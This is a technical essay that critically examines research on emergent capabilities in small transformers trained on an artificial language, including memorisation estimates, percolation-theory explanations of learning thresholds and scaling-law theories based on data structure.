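Lubana and colleagues emphasise that the network learned the verb constraints as soon as it had mastered the grammar. A simpler reason for the timing may be that the language has only 200 verbs. If these are spread evenly over the classes, there are at most 18,000 valid verb-entity pairs. By iteration 1,000 the network had seen 128,000 sentences, at least 40% of which have an ordinary verb with a subject and an object. Each pair would have appeared more than five times on average, so the network could have memorised them.

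Every version of the language has the same 200 verbs, so the experiments do not show whether adding verbs would separate the two events. With twice as many entities (1,800), the model still learned the verb constraints as soon as its grammar score peaked. As the number of properties varied from 14,800 to 38,800, the model learned the grammar and the verb constraints at about the same time, but its gains on descriptors came later with more properties. The same sequence appeared with only two classes, though it was less prominent, perhaps because random guessing would already score 50% on descriptors.

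Transformers do not learn every artificial language in stages. In *Unraveling Syntax* (2025), they learned the parts of a grammar in parallel. *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages* (2026) reports that the learning schedule depends on how many of the possible rules a grammar uses. Transformers learned dense grammars, which use many of the possible rules, one level at a time.

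### A jump and a change of slope

The verb score clearly rises suddenly. The descriptor score starts on a plateau, then bends upwards and grows roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data, so each tenfold increase in data adds about the same number of percentage points.

In an appendix to an earlier version of the paper, Lubana and colleagues describe the growth as a straight line on a plot with two logarithmic axes. That would be a power law, in which each tenfold increase in iterations multiplies the score by a fixed factor. Logarithmic growth and a power law are hard to tell apart over a short range. If the score rose from 15% at 10,000 iterations to 33% at 100,000, it would be about 24% at 32,000 iterations under logarithmic growth and 22% under a power law.

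Physicists make a similar distinction between kinds of phase transition. As *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) explains, the quantity that describes the system jumps in a first-order transition and rises smoothly from zero in a second-order one. The verb score looks more like a first-order transition and the descriptor score more like a second-order one. Lubana and colleagues explain the descriptor result with a graph-based theory that predicts a second-order transition. But the shapes of the curves do not establish that either change is a phase transition in the physicist's sense.

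The choice of score cannot fully explain the jump at 1,000 iterations, because the loss also drops there. The total loss is much smoother than the losses on the separate tasks, so a researcher looking only at the total could miss the change. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo assumed in their mirage argument that the loss on each token improves smoothly, but this does not hold for the tasks in this experiment.

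Lubana and colleagues also object to partial credit that ignores how a task works. For 10 + 11, the answers 22 and 11 each have one wrong digit, so they get the same edit distance, but 22 is numerically much closer to 21. Lubana and colleagues still tested a score of this kind, the share of words the network put in the right position when unscrambling a sentence. It rose suddenly when the network learned the grammar, but the later change is visible only on a magnified plot.

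### How far memory alone could go

Lubana and colleagues argue that a descriptor score of 30 to 35% shows that the network had gone beyond the pairs in its training data. They calculate that a network that only memorised pairs would reach about 15%, and 20% at best. Their formula, with a correction explained below, is

accuracy = 0.1 + f × min(1, 0.25BtC / (EKRf))

The 0.1 is the score from guessing, and *f* is the share of valid pairs that can occur in training, 0.15. The fraction in brackets estimates how many of those pairs the network has memorised after *t* iterations. *B* is the number of sentences per iteration, *C* the number of classes, *E* the number of entities, *K* the number of properties and *R* the number of times the network must see a pair to remember it. The factor of 0.25 is the estimated share of sentences that describe an entity.

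After 10,000 iterations, the network has seen 320,000 descriptive sentences. If memorising a pair takes four exposures, the network can have memorised about 80,000 pairs, or 33% of the 243,000 that occur in training. Multiplying that share by 0.15 and adding 0.1 gives 15%. If two exposures are enough, the result is 20%.

The formula printed in the appendix has "max" where it should have "min". With "max", it would give at least 25% throughout training, contradicting the 15% the researchers derive from it. The estimate of 0.25 also looks low, since the printed grammar gives a descriptor to 40% of sentences even without counting those with joined verb phrases. Using 0.4 raises the limit at 10,000 iterations from 15% to about 18%.

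More importantly, the limit rises during training. With four viewings per pair, the network could have memorised every available pair by about iteration 30,000, and from then on the formula gives a limit of 25%. The network's later scores should be compared with this figure, not with the 15 to 20% that applies at iteration 10,000. They are still higher, but by a smaller margin.

The formula makes sense for a test that samples valid pairs at random and checks whether the network accepts them, because most of those pairs never occur in training. It is less suited to free generation, where the network chooses the pairs itself. A network that had memorised a few valid descriptors for each entity could use only those and pass every time. A score above 25% on its own sentences therefore does not rule out memorisation.

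The probabilities that the network gives to sentences it did not generate are better evidence. Lubana and colleagues compared sentences made from training pairs, sentences made from any valid pairs, and grammatical sentences whose words do not suit each other. All three became more probable while the network was learning the grammar. Later, the sentences with valid pairs suddenly became more probable, and at the same moment those with unsuitable words became much less probable. On average, the network gave sentences made from any valid pairs only slightly lower probabilities than those made from training pairs. A network that relied on memory should have given them much lower probabilities, although the averages also include sentences that have no descriptor.

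Training does not reward this generalisation indefinitely. The best predictor would give each of an entity's 270 linked properties a probability of 1/270 and the other 1,530 properties in its class a probability of zero. A network that had learned only the classes would give all 1,800 the same probability and so have a higher loss. Learning the classes helps most while the network has trained on each pair only a few times. With much longer training, it might learn to reject valid pairs that never occur.

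### The three-part definition

Lubana and colleagues use the results to support a definition of emergence with three conditions:

- performance improves discontinuously on a task that needs the capability
- several tasks improve in this way at the same time
- the network learns regularities in the data-generating process, and the gains directly correlate with learning them

These conditions are stricter than the 2022 definition and are meant to pick out jumps with a common cause. If a network learns grammar, for example, it should improve at every task that requires grammatical sentences.

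In the earlier version, Lubana and colleagues wrote "nonlinear" instead of "discontinuous". "Nonlinear" fits the descriptor score better, because the score changes slope but does not jump.

To test the third condition, researchers need to measure the regularity separately from the tasks. Physicists call such a measurement an order parameter. It can be density when a gas becomes a liquid, or how regularly the particles are arranged when a liquid becomes a crystal. Lubana and colleagues treat the grammar score and the type checks as order parameters for learning, and say these are enough to predict roughly when the other tasks will improve.

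This works well for grammar, because a network cannot reliably unscramble a sentence without having learned the order of the parts of speech. The link between type constraints and the tasks is weaker. In the unscrambling example, each word belongs to only one part of speech, so the grammar alone determines the correct order. The network can solve it without having learned whether descriptor1496 applies to subj5. The conditional generation score does not test this either, because it only measures whether the requested words appear.

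Unscrambling descriptive sentences may instead have improved late because each descriptor is rare. With 18,000 properties, the network has seen each descriptor about 18 times on average by iteration 10,000, using the researchers' estimate of 0.25. It may have needed that long to recognise the words as descriptors and copy them reliably. Lubana and colleagues expect knowledge of the type constraints to help by narrowing down the next word. That is possible, but the matching times do not show that it caused the gain. Training a network on a language with equally rare descriptors and no type constraints would test this. If unscrambling improved just as late, the constraints would not be the cause.

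### The stricter standard from physics

Even if performance jumped on several tasks at once, Krakauer and colleagues would not call this emergence without further evidence. They point out that a computer program may not work until its final control loop is in place. Its performance then increases discontinuously, but they do not count this as emergence.

They list five conditions and say that the term typically applies when at least some of them hold: adding more components produces a new internal organisation; the system reorganises rapidly as some quantity changes; it uses a compressed representation of its data; it builds a small set of elements from which it can represent many different cases; and what it learns on one task helps it with different ones. For language models, they require at minimum that researchers identify a few summary variables inside the network that explain or predict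 its behaviour without reference to every parameter.

They insist on internal evidence because a network's outward behaviour cannot show whether training has simply copied the structure of the data into it. If it has, they see no reason to call the result emergent. In physics, simple parts that follow simple rules can produce complex behaviour, which they call "knowledge-out" emergence. A language model is instead a "knowledge-in" system, because it takes its structure from complex data and training adjusts every parameter individually.

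The artificial language experiment meets some of these demands. The verb score changes rapidly as the amount of data grows. The probabilities for unseen pairs are evidence of generalisation. However, by generalisation Krakauer and colleagues mean success in situations that differ qualitatively from training, and this network trained on all three tasks. The researchers did not test the effect of adding components, because they kept the network the same size.

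The classes would be a good example of compression, because a list that assigns each of the 900 entities and 18,000 properties to a class has 18,900 entries, compared with 243,000 training pairs. The network's treatment of unseen pairs suggests that it uses something like this list. But Lubana and colleagues do not identify a variable inside the network that represents an entity's class, so the example does not meet the minimum requirement.

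The closest evidence Lubana and colleagues offer is a record, taken every 1,000 iterations, of the network's attention, which shows which earlier words it draws on. Attention was already focused on a few words at iteration 1,000, when the grammar score peaked. In descriptive sentences, attention to the subject increased substantially only after 30,000 iterations, well after the descriptor score began to climb. The timing of the internal change therefore does not closely match that of the change in behaviour, and attention to a subject does not show that the network represents the subject's class.

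Other studies of small and medium-sized models have examined the network's internals more directly. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) tracked two measures of internal activity in Pythia-1.4B, a language model with checkpoints saved throughout training, and found that both jumped between steps 256 and 512. These order parameters describe how activity passes through the network's layers, not which rule of language it has learned.

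*Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026) comes closer to what Krakauer and colleagues ask for. Parley trained transformers on artificial grammars, calculated the loss expected at each stage and matched each stage to a hidden variable in the sentence's structure. Early in training, the network used neighbouring words and only its first few layers. Later, its middle layers held the most abstract information and its final layers refined the prediction.

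Even a variable found in this way might play no part in the network's answers. Krakauer and colleagues raise this problem with OthelloGPT, a transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and formed an internal representation of the board. They consider the evidence weak that this representation causes the network's predictions. To test for causation in the artificial language, a researcher could look for a variable that represents an entity's class, change it, and see whether the network then picks descriptors from another class.

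## Percolation as an explanation of the jump

Late in training, the transformer gave high probabilities to valid pairs of entities and descriptors that had never appeared together in its training data. Lubana and colleagues explain this with percolation theory, the mathematics of how randomly placed links join points into large clusters. Their explanation applies to the slow rise in the descriptor score but not to the jump in the verb score.

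### From seen pairs to unseen pairs

A bipartite graph has two kinds of node, here entities and properties, and each link joins a node of one kind to a node of the other. The graph has no links at the start of training. The researchers add a link between an entity and a property when the two first appear together in the training data.

In one of their examples, the training data contain the pairs marked with a 1:

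| | Walk | Stoic | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lawyer | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Telephone | 0 | 0 | 1 |

No sentence in the data mentions a stoic lawyer. But lawyers walk, men also walk, and men can be stoic, so a path of three links leads from "lawyer" to "stoic". A network could infer from this that a lawyer can be stoic. No path leads from "lawyer" to "ring", so the network has no basis for inferring that lawyers ring.

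The table is a matrix, *D*. Multiplying it by its own transpose (the same table with rows and columns swapped) gives DDᵀ, which counts the properties that each two entities share. Lubana and colleagues then define the concept propagation matrix:

T⁽ⁿ⁾ = (DDᵀ)ⁿ D

Here *n* is the number of inference steps. Each step extends the paths by two links, one to another entity and one to a property. For *n* = 1, the example gives:

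| | Walk | Stoic | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Lawyer | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Telephone | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each number counts the three-link routes between an entity and a property, including routes that go back over the same link. The entry for a stoic lawyer has changed from 0 to 1, but the entry for a ringing lawyer stays at 0 however large *n* becomes. In general, if the shortest path between an entity and a property has 2*k* + 1 links, the network needs *k* steps to connect them.

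A single shared property is enough for this kind of inference because no property in the artificial language belongs to two classes. In English, buildings and lawyers can both be tall, so the same reasoning would imply that a building can be stoic because a lawyer can.

The matrix describes which inferences the data allow. Lubana and colleagues did not find this calculation inside the transformer. They propose that the network starts to generalise when the links have joined most of a class into one cluster.

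### Counting onward links

The percolation threshold is the share of links at which such a cluster first appears. Suppose there are |E| entities and |K| properties, and each possible link is present independently with probability *p*.

Follow a link from an entity to a property. That property could also link to any of the other |E| − 1 entities, so it has p(|E| − 1) onward links on average. Each entity at the end of one of those has, in turn, p(|K| − 1) onward links to further properties. Going from one property to the next therefore multiplies the number of paths by

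p²(|E| − 1)(|K| − 1)

If this number is below 1, the paths die out and the graph consists of small, separate clusters. If it is above 1, they can keep branching until they have reached a large part of the graph. The threshold is where it equals 1, which for large graphs gives

p_c = 1/√(|E||K|)

There are |E||K| possible links, so the number needed is √(|E||K|). This is a tiny share of the total, and that share shrinks as the graph grows. The calculation assumes that paths do not loop back on themselves, which is nearly true when links are sparse.

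The general formula allows some nodes to have more possible links than others. If *k* is a node's number of possible links and ⟨ ⟩ is an average over the entities (1) or the properties (2), then

p_c = √( ⟨k⟩₁⟨k⟩₂ / (⟨k(k−1)⟩₁⟨k(k−1)⟩₂) )

The chance that a random link leads to a particular node is proportional to the node's number of links, *k*. That node has *k* − 1 other links to follow, so the average number of onward links is ⟨k(k−1)⟩/⟨k⟩. A few very well-connected nodes raise this average and lower the percolation threshold, which matters for natural data.

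### One class of 90 entities and 1,800 properties

Links in the artificial language never cross from one class to another, so each class has to connect separately. A class has 90 entities and 1,800 properties, which make 162,000 possible pairs. The threshold is √162,000, or about 402 links, which is 0.25% of the pairs. At the threshold, each entity has 4.5 links on average, and fewer than a quarter of the properties have any.

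Only 15% of the pairs in a class can occur in training, but this hardly changes the threshold. Applying the general formula to those 24,300 pairs gives about 405 links.

Above the threshold, two equations give the size of the largest cluster. Let *s* be the share of entities in the cluster and *r* the share of properties, and let *a* and *b* be the average number of links per entity and per property. An entity is outside the cluster only if none of its links leads to a property inside it, and the same holds for properties, so

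s = 1 − e^(−ar) and r = 1 − e^(−bs)

The table solves these for one class. The numbers are arithmetic, not measurements.

| Links | Multiple of threshold | Entities in the cluster | Properties in the cluster | Pairs with both in the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 402 | 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 443 | 1.1 | 28% | 7% | 2% |
| 604 | 1.5 | 79% | 23% | 18% |
| 805 | 2 | 96% | 35% | 33% |
| 1,207 | 3 | over 99% | 49% | 49% |

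The row for 805 links can be checked from the average number of links, which is 8.94 per entity and 0.447 per property. If 35% of properties are in the cluster, the share of entities outside it is e^(−8.94 × 0.35), or about 4%. If 96% of entities are in it, the share of properties outside is e^(−0.447 × 0.96), or about 65%. Most of those properties are outside because they have not yet appeared with any entity in training.

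These equations describe very large graphs. With only 90 entities, random variation would make the threshold less sharp, and some fairly large clusters would already exist at 402 links.

### A bend instead of a vertical jump

The cluster in the table grows continuously from zero. Lubana and colleagues show that just above the threshold its size is proportional to (p − p_c)^β with β = 1, so it grows linearly. A plot of cluster size against the number of links is therefore flat up to the threshold and then bends upwards, which is why the theory predicts a second-order transition.

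The bend should be even gentler in a test of unseen pairs, because the network can infer a pair only if both the entity and the property are in the cluster. Just above the threshold, the cluster's share of entities and its share of properties each grow in proportion to the distance from the threshold, so the share of pairs, which is their product, grows with the square of that distance. At 1.1 times the threshold, the cluster contains 28% of the entities but only 2% of the pairs.

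This agrees with the bend in the measured descriptor score, but the later part of the curve fits less well. If the change of slope marked the threshold and links kept accumulating at the same rate, the cluster would include about 89% of pairs by the time the network had trained ten times as long. The descriptor score had reached only 30 to 35% after about that much training. The network may need more than a bare path before it uses a pair, but then cluster size alone does not predict the score.

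### Testing the square root

The most specific prediction is that the number of training steps to the threshold should be proportional to √(|E||K|), if every step adds about the same number of new links. With the number of entities fixed, a language with four times as many properties should reach its turning point after twice as many steps.

Lubana and colleagues trained networks on 16 languages with 14,800 to 38,800 properties and plotted each score against the number of iterations divided by √|K|. If the turning points scale with √|K|, they should all fall at the same place on this horizontal axis.

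It did so for both the descriptor score and the average probability that the network gave to a valid descriptor when generating text freely. The exponent stayed at 0.5 when the researchers doubled the number of entities to 1,800 and when they reduced the classes from ten to two.

This supports the theory, because the researchers had a reason to expect an exponent of 0.5 in particular. If the network had to see each pair a fixed number of times, the turning point should be proportional to the number of properties, which would mean an exponent of 1.

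The test does not distinguish very precisely between exponents, though. The largest language has only 2.6 times as many properties as the smallest, so an exponent of 0.5 moves the turning point by a factor of 1.6 over that range, and an exponent of 1 by a factor of 2.6. The researchers mostly judged the exponent by how well the curves lined up. For the average probability in free writing, they say that any exponent from 0.5 to 1 could give the best overall match, and they chose 0.5 because it aligns the turning points better. For some measures, they also rescaled the vertical axis by a power of the number of properties. This is reasonable because these measures are only proxies for the size of the cluster, but it also makes the curves easier to align.

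The number of entities should matter as much as the number of properties. Doubling the entities should delay the turning point by a factor of 1.4. The researchers checked that the exponent for properties stayed the same with 1,800 entities, but that doesn't test this prediction.

### The exponents for unscrambling

In the unscrambling task, the point at which the network started to get descriptive sentences right scaled with |K| to the power 1.5, rather than with the square root. In the arXiv version of the paper, Lubana and colleagues also report that the exponent rose to nearly 2 with 1,800 entities. They don't explain either value, but they suspect that the network has to learn a separate procedure for unscrambling, and that the time this takes depends on the complexity of the language.

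An exponent of 1.5 is too large for several simple explanations, including the rarity of each descriptor. If the network only needed a fixed number of examples of each descriptor to copy it reliably, the turning point should move in proportion to the number of properties, |K|. It moved by a factor of about 4.2 while |K| grew by a factor of 2.6. By its turning point, the network trained on the largest language had therefore received about 1.6 times as many examples of each descriptor as the network trained on the smallest. Rarity may still contribute to the delay, but something else makes each descriptor harder to use when there are more of them.

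Other measurements on the same task do follow the square root. The researchers checked how highly the network ranked the correct descriptor among all possible next words, and how often that descriptor was in the top |K|/|C|, the number of properties in a class. Both measurements had turning points that moved with an exponent of about 0.5. Perhaps the network first learns roughly which descriptors suit an entity, and learns to pick out the exact word much later.

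For unscrambling, the researchers also located the turning points without judging them by eye. They fitted two straight lines to each curve and used the point where the lines met. This gave an exponent of 1.4, which the theory does not explain. They did not do the same for the descriptor score because they found it hard to define a suitable fit, so its exponent is less well measured.

### How many pairs the network had seen

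A correct exponent does not show that the threshold is in the right place. If the turning point always came at 50 times the predicted number of links, it would still scale with the square root. The experimental details allow a rough estimate of the number of links.

By the researchers' estimate, each iteration brings 32 descriptive sentences, or 3.2 for each of the ten classes. If all 24,300 available pairs in a class are equally likely, then after *N* descriptive sentences the network has seen about

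24,300 × (1 − e^(−N/24,300))

different pairs. By iteration 10,000, where Lubana and colleagues place the turning point, *N* is 32,000 and the network has seen about 17,800 pairs per class. This is 44 times the threshold of 402. By then, practically every entity and property in the class belongs to a single cluster.

The network passed 402 links at around iteration 130, when it had just begun to write grammatical sentences. A larger estimate of the share of descriptive sentences would put that point earlier.

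The turning point itself is uncertain. Captions in the paper's appendix put a change of slope on the other two tasks between 1,000 and 7,000 iterations, depending on the number of properties, and say that this is also when the descriptor score starts to improve. But even at iteration 1,000 the network had seen about 3,000 pairs per class, more than seven times the threshold. (A sevenfold spread would also be far too wide for a square root law, which allows a factor of 1.6, although the captions may only be approximate.)

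Lubana and colleagues claim only that the turning point is proportional to √(|E||K|), which is consistent with the estimate. But the estimate is evidence against their further suggestion that the transformer generalises at the percolation threshold. It also undermines the conversion from number of links to number of iterations. New links accumulate in proportion to training time only while most pairs are new, and training had already covered 73% of the available pairs by iteration 10,000.

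One way to save the theory is to assume that the network needs to see a pair several times before the pair counts as a link. With the four exposures the researchers assumed for memorisation, a class would reach the threshold at around iteration 7,300, close to the observed turning point.

However, requiring repetition improves the predicted time but makes the predicted scaling wrong, and the scaling was the main evidence for the theory. When there are more pairs, it takes disproportionately longer for any of them to come up four times, so the turning point would move with |K| to the power of about 0.85 instead of 0.5.

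### If the network can take only a few steps

The percolation threshold applies only if the network can follow a path of any length. A path through a large cluster may have many links, and a transformer with two layers may not be able to follow it. Training might partly replace path-following by gradually giving similar internal representations to entities that share properties, but the theory does not specify what a step along a path corresponds to in the network.

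In the appendix to the arXiv version, Lubana and colleagues consider a network that can take only *n* steps. It can then connect an entity to a property only if the path between them has at most 2n + 1 links. If ⟨k⟩₁ and ⟨k⟩₂ are the average numbers of links per entity and per property, an entity can reach about

⟨k⟩₁ⁿ⁺¹ ⟨k⟩₂ⁿ

properties. The appendix stops there, but one can work out how the exponent changes. With *M* links in total, ⟨k⟩₁ is M/|E| and ⟨k⟩₂ is M/|K|. For an entity to reach a fixed share of all the properties, the expression has to be proportional to |K|, and solving for *M* gives

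M ∝ (|E||K|)^((n+1)/(2n+1))

The exponent is 1 with no steps, because the network has learned only the pairs in its training data. It falls to 2/3 with one step and 3/5 with two, and approaches 1/2 as the number of steps grows.

Limiting the number of steps also removes the threshold. With M links and n steps, the number of properties within reach grows smoothly as M²ⁿ⁺¹, so with one step it grows as the cube of the number of links. On a plot, this curve stays low and then climbs, so it could easily be mistaken for a transition.

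For one class, with a single step allowed, the network needs about 2,970 links to average one path per pair. It reaches that number near iteration 1,000, compared with iteration 130 for unlimited steps. Iteration 1,000 is at the early end of the range for the observed turning point. An exponent of 2/3 would move the turning point by a factor of 1.9 across the 16 languages, compared with 1.6 for the square root. Matching curves by eye may not be precise enough to distinguish the two exponents.

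### Other reasons for a square root

Lubana and colleagues mention a possible rival explanation, based on community detection. In community detection, researchers try to recover hidden groups in a graph where links are more common within groups than between them. The number of links needed to detect the groups scales the same way as the percolation threshold.

In this language, connection and community detection are hard to tell apart because no links run between classes, so any path between two nodes shows that they belong together. The two would differ in a noisier language where, for example, a few sentences paired lawyers with ringing. The clusters for people and telephones would soon merge, and connection alone would no longer distinguish them. A network that detected communities could still separate them because most links would stay within a group.

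An even simpler alternative explanation is that the network compares entities two at a time. It may treat "man" and "lawyer" as similar once it has seen them with enough of the same properties, which would resemble the grouping by shared contexts that Favero and colleagues found in their artificial grammar. If each entity in a class has been seen with *k* properties out of |K|, two entities share k²/|K| of them on average, which equals one when *k* is √|K|. This rule also gives a square root, but it doesn't require a large cluster or long paths.

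For a class with 1,800 properties, *k* would be about 42, or roughly 3,820 links for 90 entities. The network reaches this number around iteration 1,300. If the network needed several shared properties, the turning point would come later, but the exponent would stay the same as long as the required number did not depend on |K|.

The following table compares these possibilities. All the predictions are arithmetic based on the same estimate of 3.2 descriptive sentences per class and iteration.

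| What the network needs | Power of the number of properties | Predicted iteration |
|---|---|---|
| A path of any length, with each pair seen once | 0.5 | 130 |
| A path of at most three links, with each pair seen once | 0.67 | 1,000 |
| One shared property between two entities, on average | 0.5 | 1,300 |
| A path of any length, with each pair seen four times | about 0.85 | 7,300 |
| Measured for the descriptor score | about 0.5 | 1,000 to 10,000 |

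The explanation that the network compares entities in pairs fits both measurements at least as well as percolation does, so the square root alone is weak evidence for percolation. The fit doesn't prove the pairwise explanation either, especially since one can choose how many shared properties it requires.

Changing the number of entities or classes could help distinguish percolation from pairwise comparison. Doubling the number of entities would delay the turning point by a factor of 1.4 under percolation and 2 under pairwise comparison. Dividing the same entities and properties into two classes instead of ten would not move the turning point under percolation, because the total number of links needed is still √(|E||K|). Under pairwise comparison, the same change would delay it by a factor of about 2.2, because shared properties become less likely in larger classes. Networks have already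 been trained in both settings, so the existing runs could be used to check this.

### Later uses of the idea, and a more direct test

The claims for the theory grew over time. The workshop paper, *The Concept Percolation Hypothesis* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024), called it a "qualitative theory". The peer-reviewed version describes it as a formal model that predicts how the point of emergence shifts, although its conclusion claims only "a strong qualitative match". The more modest, qualitative claim fits the evidence better.

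Other researchers have used percolation differently. *From Approximation to Emergence* presents a version in which the nodes are regularities of a grammar and the links connect those that can be combined. In this version, a capability appears when the regularities it needs join into one large component. The idea is broader than the original, where the nodes are single words, and it cannot be tested by counting word pairs. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) links neighbouring data points if a network can treat them the same way. Neither model replicates the square root test.

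In the original experiment, the number of links rises with the length of training. A direct test would separate the two by letting far fewer pairs ever appear. The original experiment allowed 15% of the pairs in each class, about 60 times the threshold. If only 0.2% were allowed, or 324 links per class, percolation theory predicts that the network could never learn the whole class, however long it trained. At 0.5%, or 810 links, nearly all the entities would be connected.

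If a network learned the class from 324 links, that would be strong evidence against the theory. Failure would be harder to interpret, because a network can easily memorise so few pairs, and further training would then do little to make it generalise.

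## Thresholds when the data are natural

In the artificial language, each entity had 270 linked properties, and the researchers knew every valid pair. In natural text, a few words occur with almost every other word while most occur with very few, and nobody has a full list of which entities and properties belong together. Both differences change what percolation theory predicts.

### The effect of a few very common words

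The general percolation formula depends on how unevenly the possible links are spread over the nodes. If entities and properties have the same distribution, it simplifies to

p_c = ⟨k⟩ / ⟨k(k−1)⟩

Suppose that nodes have 100 possible links on average. If every node has exactly 100, the threshold is 100/(100 × 99), or about 0.0101. If instead 1% of the nodes have 9,010 possible links and the rest have 10, the average is still 100, but ⟨k(k−1)⟩ rises from 9,900 to 811,800. The few nodes with many possible links lower the threshold by a factor of 82, to about 0.00012. These figures are a worked example and were not measured from any text.

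The cluster that forms at this very low threshold consists almost entirely of the common nodes, though. To see how it grows, let *v* be the probability that a possible link is present and leads into the cluster. For a very large graph,

v = p(1 − ⟨k(1−v)^(k−1)⟩/⟨k⟩)

and a node with *k* possible links is in the cluster with probability 1 − (1 − v)^k. The table solves this for both examples.

| Possible links present | Uniform graph: nodes in the cluster | Uneven graph: common nodes in the cluster | Uneven graph: rare nodes in the cluster |
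|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.05% | 0% | 98% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 0% | 100% | 9% |
| 2% | 80% | 100% | 17% |
| 7% | over 99% | 100% | 50% |

The uneven graph passes its threshold much earlier, but half of its rare nodes join only when about 7% of the links are present. In the uniform graph, half of the nodes have joined at 1.4%. If a network learned in this way, its score on a test of common words would rise early and steeply. A test on words drawn evenly from the dictionary would contain mostly rare ones, so the score would climb slowly, with no visible bend at the threshold.

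The square-root law also fails. In a uniform graph, doubling the number of entities and properties doubles the number of links needed to reach the threshold. In the uneven example, doubling the number of rare nodes on both sides raises that number by only about 21%, because nodes are connected mostly through the common ones.

Common words, such as "tall", also tend to apply to many classes. A cluster connected by such words would join people to buildings long before it included most of the words that apply to people.

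### Growth above the threshold

In many real networks, the share of nodes with *k* links falls as a power law, k^(−λ), with no neat divide between common and rare nodes. Such a distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that very well-connected nodes are rare but numerous enough to affect the whole network. A smaller λ means a heavier tail.

Cohen, ben-Avraham and Havlin (2002), in *Percolation Critical Exponents in Scale-Free Networks*, calculated how the largest cluster grows in such networks. Just above the threshold, its size is again proportional to (p − p_c)^β. For the artificial language β was 1, but with a heavy tail it depends on λ:

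| Tail | Threshold in a very large network | β |
|---|---|---|
| λ above 4 | Above zero | 1 |
| λ between 3 and 4 | Above zero | 1/(λ − 3) |
| λ between 2 and 3 | Zero | 1/(3 − λ) |

With λ = 3.5, β is 2, so doubling the distance from the threshold makes the cluster four times as large. With λ = 3.25, β is 4, and the same doubling makes it 16 times as large. The curve rises so slowly just above the threshold that it would be hard to see where the rise begins.

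Below λ = 3, ⟨k²⟩ grows without limit as the network gets larger, and the threshold shrinks towards zero. With λ = 2.5, a network with a thousand times as many nodes has a threshold about ten times lower. Cohen and colleagues place most naturally occurring networks in this range. If the links between entities and properties in text have a tail this heavy, there is no fixed share of links at which connection begins. A heavy tail on one side of a bipartite graph is enough, because the general formula multiplies the averages from the two sides.

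These results need some care when applied to a training run, because Cohen and colleagues remove nodes from a finished network, while training adds links between existing nodes. According to the review *Percolation on complex networks* (2021), removing nodes gives a different β from adding links when λ is between 2 and 3. Cohen and colleagues' equation for the size of the cluster gives β = 1/(3 − λ) for adding links and β = 1 + 1/(3 − λ) for removing nodes.

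Exponents of this kind are also difficult to check. *Self-similar Dynamics in Percolation and Sandpile* (2026) explains that they are hard to confirm precisely even in computer simulations, because finite networks depart strongly from the theory. A training curve would be a much worse way to check them, since it is noisy and nobody knows how a test score depends on cluster size.

### Separate pieces or one smooth whole

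Ari Brill's *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* applies percolation to the data rather than the training process. In the model by Lubana and colleagues, training adds links, so a network can cross the threshold as it learns. Brill instead treats the share of links as a fixed property of the task, so his threshold separates two kinds of data.

Brill treats every possible input as a point on a grid with many dimensions, and links two neighbouring points if the same rule gives the right answer for both. A cluster of linked points is a set of inputs that a single rule covers. A language model might need one rule to write sonnets and another to choose chess moves. Brill assumes the links are random because the format of the input, such as pixels or tokens, has little to do with its meaning.

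Below the threshold, the data form many separate clusters, and a network can learn the rule for each one independently. Above it, one cluster contains most of the inputs. The network then has to learn a single complicated function, and its error falls smoothly as it fits that function in finer detail.

Near the threshold, a few clusters are large and most are small. In a space with many dimensions, a cluster's size is proportional to 1/k², where *k* is now its rank, so the largest is four times the size of the second and nine times the size of the third. Learning a cluster reduces the loss roughly in proportion to its size, so a model with limited capacity does best to learn the largest clusters first.

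Even separate pieces need not produce jumps, because the network learns each rule gradually and many at the same time. In the case Brill derives for a common type of network, the error on a cluster is inversely proportional to the capacity the network devotes to it, once that capacity exceeds a minimum. The network starts devoting capacity to the 100th-largest cluster when its total capacity is about 460 units. Halving the error on that cluster takes about 2.3 times that total capacity, and cutting it by 90% takes 15 times that total. (These numbers are calculated from his formulas.) As total capacity grows, the score on that subtask would therefore stay flat and then improve slowly.

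The evidence for the theory is thin. Brill simulated clusters and tested his formulas with nearest-neighbour regression, which predicts a value by copying it from the closest known example. The results matched the formulas well, although he had to fit a separate constant for each cluster. A later project that he mentored, *investigating neural scaling laws emerging from deep data*, ran a similar test with neural networks on a single cluster. The theory predicted that the error would fall with an exponent of −1, but the fitted exponents were about −0.7 and −0.5. The exponent matched the prediction only with particular target functions and over short ranges of data.

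The comparison with language models is also inconclusive. Brill predicts that the loss falls as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.5. The developers of Chinchilla measured 0.28, and a reanalysis of their results gave 0.37. He takes this to mean that language models could use data more efficiently, but the theory could also be wrong. For model size, he predicts an exponent of either 1 or about 0.39, depending on how one converts capacity into parameters, and the measured value is about 0.35.

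Nobody yet knows which side of the threshold natural text is on. Brill leans towards the side with separate clusters, because language models handle so many different tasks. He also argues that useful data sets are probably close to the threshold, because a network could only memorise data far below it and would learn extremely inefficiently from data far above it. This is a reasonable argument about which data people choose to train on, but it is not based on measurement.

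### Pieces inside pieces

In *Representation Learning on a Random Lattice*, Brill (2025) extends the theory to what a network represents internally. He distinguishes context features, which identify the cluster an input belongs to, from component features, which locate the input within its cluster. He expects many of both below the threshold and few of both just above it. Far above it, he expects many component features and no context features. In principle, researchers could use these proportions to work out which kind of data a network learned from.

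The clusters are also self-similar, meaning that parts of a large cluster statistically resemble whole clusters. A network might first learn to recognise computer code, then Python, then a particular Python library. Self-similarity makes a jump harder to define, because the number of pieces depends on how finely one divides the data.

In *Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability*, Brill and Carlson (2026) built artificial data with this structure. They repeatedly split each cluster in two, gave each part a random hidden value, and computed the correct answer for a point from the values of all the parts that contain it. A network trained on these data explained 94% of the variation in the answers for a single large cluster and 88% for many clusters. Linear probes read the hidden values more accurately from the network's internal activity than from the raw input.

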